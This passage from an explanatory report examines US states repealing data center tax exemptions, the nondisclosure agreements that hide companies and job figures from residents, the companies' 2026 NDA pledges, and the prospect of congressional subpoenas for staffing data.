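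- **Ohio:** The governor imposed a moratorium on exemptions.
- **Virginia:** Legislators ended their regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the exemption. They later kept it but approved the country's first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026).
- **Washington:** The state ended its exemption for replacement servers, which the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. The governor now wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centers, raising at least $25 million more, Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

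Repealing the tax exemptions could raise the cost of new projects by "upwards of 7%", according to *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). That is plausible where sales taxes are highest. If two-thirds of a project's spending is taxable, a 10 percent tax adds nearly 7 percent to its cost. At Virginia's average rate of 5.85 percent, the increase would be about 4 percent.

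There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a project moving because of a 2026 repeal. It is too early to conclude much from that, since companies choose sites years in advance and may keep exemptions they already have. A later decline in construction would be hard to interpret, because the public opposition that leads a state to repeal its exemption can also stop data centers from getting permits, and companies may rush to qualify before a repeal takes effect.

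Washington was sensible to start by taxing replacement servers. A company choosing a site for a new campus can compare states, but one that already has a building, a power connection and trained staff would have to abandon them to avoid a tax on its next set of servers. The share of investment that depends on the tax break is therefore probably much lower for replacements than for new sites, so a state can tax replacements with less risk of losing investment. The main danger is that companies planning new campuses will expect to be taxed the same way later and build elsewhere.

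## What companies and governments keep secret

States deciding whether to keep their tax breaks usually can't check how many jobs they got in return. Companies rarely publish headcounts for individual data centers, and state governments release little of what they know. A nondisclosure agreement may also keep residents from learning who is behind a project before it is approved.

### The headcounts the senators could not get

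InternetUA and Tom's Hardware do not report which companies declined to give the senators full figures for permanent staff, or why, so it would be unfair to assume that any particular company refused. Tom's Hardware writes that "many" developers allegedly refused, which is an exaggeration because the senators questioned only seven companies.

Some of the seven companies publish job figures for selected sites, so they evidently don't treat every site's headcount as a trade secret. Figures for Meta's sites in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and Sarpy County, Nebraska, are public. Amazon promised at least 500 jobs when it announced a $10 billion campus in Richmond County, North Carolina, in June 2025.

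Job promises made before construction don't show how many people work at a data center five years later. Companies are also more likely to publicize a site with 300 workers than one with 30, so the published examples probably overstate staffing at a typical data center.

Companies have current headcounts they could give a senator, at least in Virginia, where they report their jobs to the state every year to keep their sales tax exemption.

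### How a nondisclosure agreement works

Data center builders have for years asked local officials to sign NDAs before discussing a potential project, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. The signers can include elected officials, county staff and state agencies. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, also names landowners as signers and says that data centers' contracts with utilities are often confidential.

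Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) are common in data center deals. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington looked at 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center and found NDAs in 25. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* repeats that figure. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) describes complaints about NDAs from residents of dozens of places, including Mason County, Kentucky.

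On March 1, 2023, Pima County, Arizona, signed a confidentiality agreement about Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data center that Amazon's cloud division was considering there. The county agreed to keep even the existence of the talks secret unless Amazon consented in writing or public-records law required disclosure, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). The restriction could last five years.

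In June 2025, 27 months after the nondisclosure agreement was signed, Pima County's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell land for Project Blue. Records confirming Amazon's role came out only that fall, according to AZ Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025). One changed vote would have stopped the sale, so disclosing Amazon's role earlier could have changed the outcome.

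The agreement also barred the county from naming the data center's eventual user to its own staff unless the law required it. Staff who review a project under such terms may know little more about it than the public does.

An NDA can make a public hearing much less useful. Residents may know little or nothing about a project until it appears on a voting agenda, ABC News reports, and a code name or an outside developer often hides the company involved. Officials who have signed an NDA can't answer some of the obvious questions, and other officials may not know the answers.

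Confidentiality agreements mostly delay the release of public records. A county can't sign away its duties under a public-records law, and Pima County acknowledged this in its agreement. But the county had to give the company 10 days' notice before releasing records, so the company could ask a court to block the release. Arizona requires only 24 hours' public notice of a meeting's agenda. A resident who first heard of the project from the agenda could request the records that day and still not see them before the vote.

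Even when the records arrive, they may not reveal much. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) describes heavily redacted agreements between data center companies and Georgia governments. In a development agreement with one county's water and sewer authority, even the company's name was blacked out.

The company's name is usually a more important secret than its job promises, which companies like to advertise. Residents who know that Meta is coming to their town can call Sarpy County, ask how many people work at Meta's data center there, and compare that number with the promise. They can't do this if they know only a code name.

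### Why companies want secrecy

The best argument for NDAs is that they help companies avoid paying inflated prices for land. Suppose a company needs 1,000 acres from ten owners, and farmland nearby sells for $10,000 an acre. If the owners learn that one of the world's richest companies is buying, they may hold out for $50,000 an acre. That would add $40 million, a real cost but only 0.4 percent of a $10 billion campus. The argument also stops applying once the company has the land under contract, which can happen well before the county votes on zoning or taxes.

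Secrecy can also help developers get better subsidies and play one location off against another, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). Counties have good reason not to sign NDAs, because whatever a company gains in a subsidy negotiation comes from taxpayers, and two counties with separate NDAs can't compare offers.

Microsoft's *Putting communities first* gives commercial sensitivity and early security considerations as reasons for the company's past agreements. Both are sensible reasons to withhold some documents. A building permit application, for example, may include detailed specifications and security controls, such as camera locations, that don't need to be public. But neither reason justifies hiding who is building, how much power the site will use or how many people will work there, and a large campus is hard to hide once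 construction starts.

Some developers also say NDAs help them avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules", according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. An official who knew that a small listed company was about to win a huge contract could profit by trading its shares. But announcing the project publicly would also solve that problem, so the argument supports a short period of secrecy at most.

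Critics reply that the public can't hold officials to terms it has never seen. If a company breaks a job promise in a confidential agreement, residents don't know they have grounds to complain. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against corporate concentration, argues that companies use NDAs to prevent public input on projects that taxpayers will subsidize. The senators' report similarly argues that NDAs with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft limited public scrutiny of deals on taxes, electricity rates and infrastructure.

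Secrecy can hurt developers too. Anita Verma-Lallian, who has data center projects in Arizona, told the Associated Press that hiding a company's involvement "raises people's suspicion as to what's truly happening".

NDAs are also not always necessary, despite their wide use. Microsoft built data centers in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, without signing any, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft’s pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026).

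### What each company promised in 2026

In March 2026, Microsoft became the first of the big companies to give up NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed on October 2. According to InternetUA, Google and Meta had not agreed to do so when the senators finished their report. Google changed its position within two weeks of the report's publication.

| Company | Position on NDAs with governments | Exceptions and doubts |
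|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | ended them in March 2026 and is working to terminate existing ones | keeps NDAs for land purchases and still protects trade secrets |
| Amazon | announced on October 2 that it no longer uses them with government agencies | has not said whether old agreements still apply or whether its contractors can sign new ones |
| Google | had stopped requiring them by October 21 | had not agreed to this when the senators wrote their report |
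| Meta | was "reviewing" its use of them on October 21 | has made no commitment |

Microsoft's policy is the clearest because it covers existing agreements. Rima Alaily, the company's general counsel for infrastructure, said Microsoft would keep using NDAs when it buys land, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That limit seems reasonable, since it protects the company's bargaining position with landowners without silencing officials.

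Amazon's policy has a bigger gap because it may not cover contractors. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said in a statement, "We no longer use non-disclosure agreements with government agencies," according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026) understates this by reporting only that Amazon would consider stopping. But WIRED found an NDA that a contractor had used on an Amazon project, and Novaknown reports that Amazon did not answer when WIRED asked whether the new policy covers contractors. Developers often do the early work with local governments, so a policy that leaves them out could change very little.

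### What governments withhold

A local government can refuse to sign an NDA. Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed one and later put its data center proposal on hold. Clint Moses, a Republican state representative whose district includes the city, wants voters to hold officials accountable for signing.

State agencies sometimes encourage the secrecy. Maryland's Commerce Department pushed NDAs while Amazon was considering a site in Frederick County, according to Boondoggle's *Amazon's Secret Data Center Dealings*. A local group, the Sugarloaf Alliance, had to win a court case to get records of the county's communications with Amazon. In Orange County, Virginia, ten local officials signed NDAs for Amazon's benefit, and the county released the agreements only after the Piedmont Environmental Council sued.

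Hawkins (2026) reported for NPR, in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, that state and local officials in Louisiana signed agreements that hid negotiations from residents of the area around Boyce. State officials have their own reasons for secrecy, because they compete with other states for projects and a public fight over a site can send the company elsewhere.

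Governments also disclose little after a deal is done. The subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First found that only 11 states name the companies that receive their data center subsidies, and only five of those give the amounts. None publishes both the number of jobs a company promised and the number it delivered. About 25 other states exempt data centers from sales tax without naming the companies that benefit.

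This is a serious failure, and the states share the blame with the companies. Legislatures in states that already collect annual job reports could make publication a condition of the tax break. States that don't collect the reports could require companies to file them, and publish them, on the same condition. A company that objected could decline the exemption and pay the tax.

Because of these practices, residents may hear nothing about jobs while officials negotiate. The company then promises a large number of jobs when it announces the project, but residents may hear nothing more after the site opens, so the promised number is usually the only one they see.

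### Letters, state laws and the federal energy survey

On March 31, 2026, Blumenthal wrote to state utility regulators, including those in Alabama and Arizona, to ask whether data center companies had requested secrecy about energy, water, grid changes or environmental effects (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). He asked for a response by April 20 with the number of requests, the names of those who made them and copies of any agreements. He also asked about NDAs signed by other officials, other obstacles to getting accurate information, and whether the regulators would release the agreements they had.

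None of his five questions is about jobs. He invited regulators to add information about economic burdens, but they were the wrong people to ask about employment because utility commissions review power plants and rates. Promises about jobs are more likely to be in the files of a county or an economic development agency.

Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle on September 29, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026). He asked about nondisclosure agreements that conceal public incentives and exemptions from tax, environmental and zoning laws, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026). Raskin's inquiry is closer to the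 dispute over jobs than Blumenthal's, because job promises often come with the incentives.

Raskin's letters probably weren't the main cause of Amazon's new policy, even though the company announced it three days after them. The same announcement included a $1 billion community investment program, which a company is unlikely to put together in three days. Garman also said that more than 100 proposed moratoriums on data centers were under consideration, a much bigger threat to Amazon's plans than a letter from a member of the minority party. In December, Raskin extended his inquiry to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and its projects in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, according to Common Dreams' *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (2026).

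Some states and localities have tried to restrict nondisclosure agreements. A Wisconsin bill would have barred local governments from signing ones that hide details of data centers from the public, but it stalled in the legislature. The Business Index's *Big Tech's Secret AI Data Center Deals Have Become a Political Liability* (2026) also mentions a Pennsylvania ban and a bipartisan bill in the House. Pima County changed its policy in September 2025 and must now disclose a company's name before any vote on its project. The rule is modest, since the disclosure could still come shortly before the vote, but it would have let residents learn who was behind Project Blue.

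A law that bars a county from signing nondisclosure agreements applies to every developer, contractor and shell company that approaches the county. A company's promise, such as Microsoft's, binds only that company, which can later withdraw it.

The federal government plans to collect more data on data centers' energy use. The Energy Information Administration plans a mandatory survey after three voluntary pilot studies, which it planned to finish by September 30, 2026. The pilots covered Texas, Washington State, and the area around Northern Virginia and the District of Columbia, and a company had to report on only one of its data centers. Warren's office says the mandatory survey will cover data centers and their energy use, and the office's announcement does not mention jobs.

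The survey will also take time, because federal law requires a 60-day public comment period for a new survey, followed by a review at the White House budget office. An agency that began in October 2026 could hardly send out questionnaires before early 2027.

If the agency publishes power figures for individual sites, they could supply the megawatts in the jobs-per-megawatt ratio. Counting the jobs from federal payroll records would require a separate industry code for data centers. The lack of one helps explain why Bahar and Wright describe the debate as "missing crucial jobs data". Even a new code would not reveal the number of workers in a county with a single data center, because the government withholds figures that would identify one employer.

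### Subpoenas after January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs will then decide what to investigate, and the committees will be able to issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Raskin is in line to lead the House Judiciary Committee, Blumenthal the investigations subcommittee and Warren the Banking Committee, if they remain the senior Democrats on those panels.

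Blumenthal's subcommittee is the most natural place to continue the senators' inquiry, because its main purpose is to investigate. Warren would find it harder to use the Banking Committee to ask how many technicians work at a data center, though she could use it to examine how companies finance the buildings.

In November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). A moratorium would need either the signature of President Trump, who supports the construction, or enough votes to override his veto, but a committee can issue a subpoena without his approval.

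A committee subpoena needs a legitimate legislative purpose, which a bill on disclosure or tax breaks would easily provide. The company can negotiate what it hands over, and enforcing the subpoena in court may take months. Most companies would probably comply, though, because a long court fight to avoid disclosing how many people work in a building would look bad. An NDA would not excuse them, since a private contract can't override a congressional subpoena.

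The simplest request would be for a list of sites, with the power capacity and the number of employees and full-time contractors at each. A committee could learn even more by demanding the internal staffing forecasts a company made before it applied for tax breaks, along with what it told local officials at the time. Comparing the two should show whether the company promised a county more permanent jobs than it expected to create.
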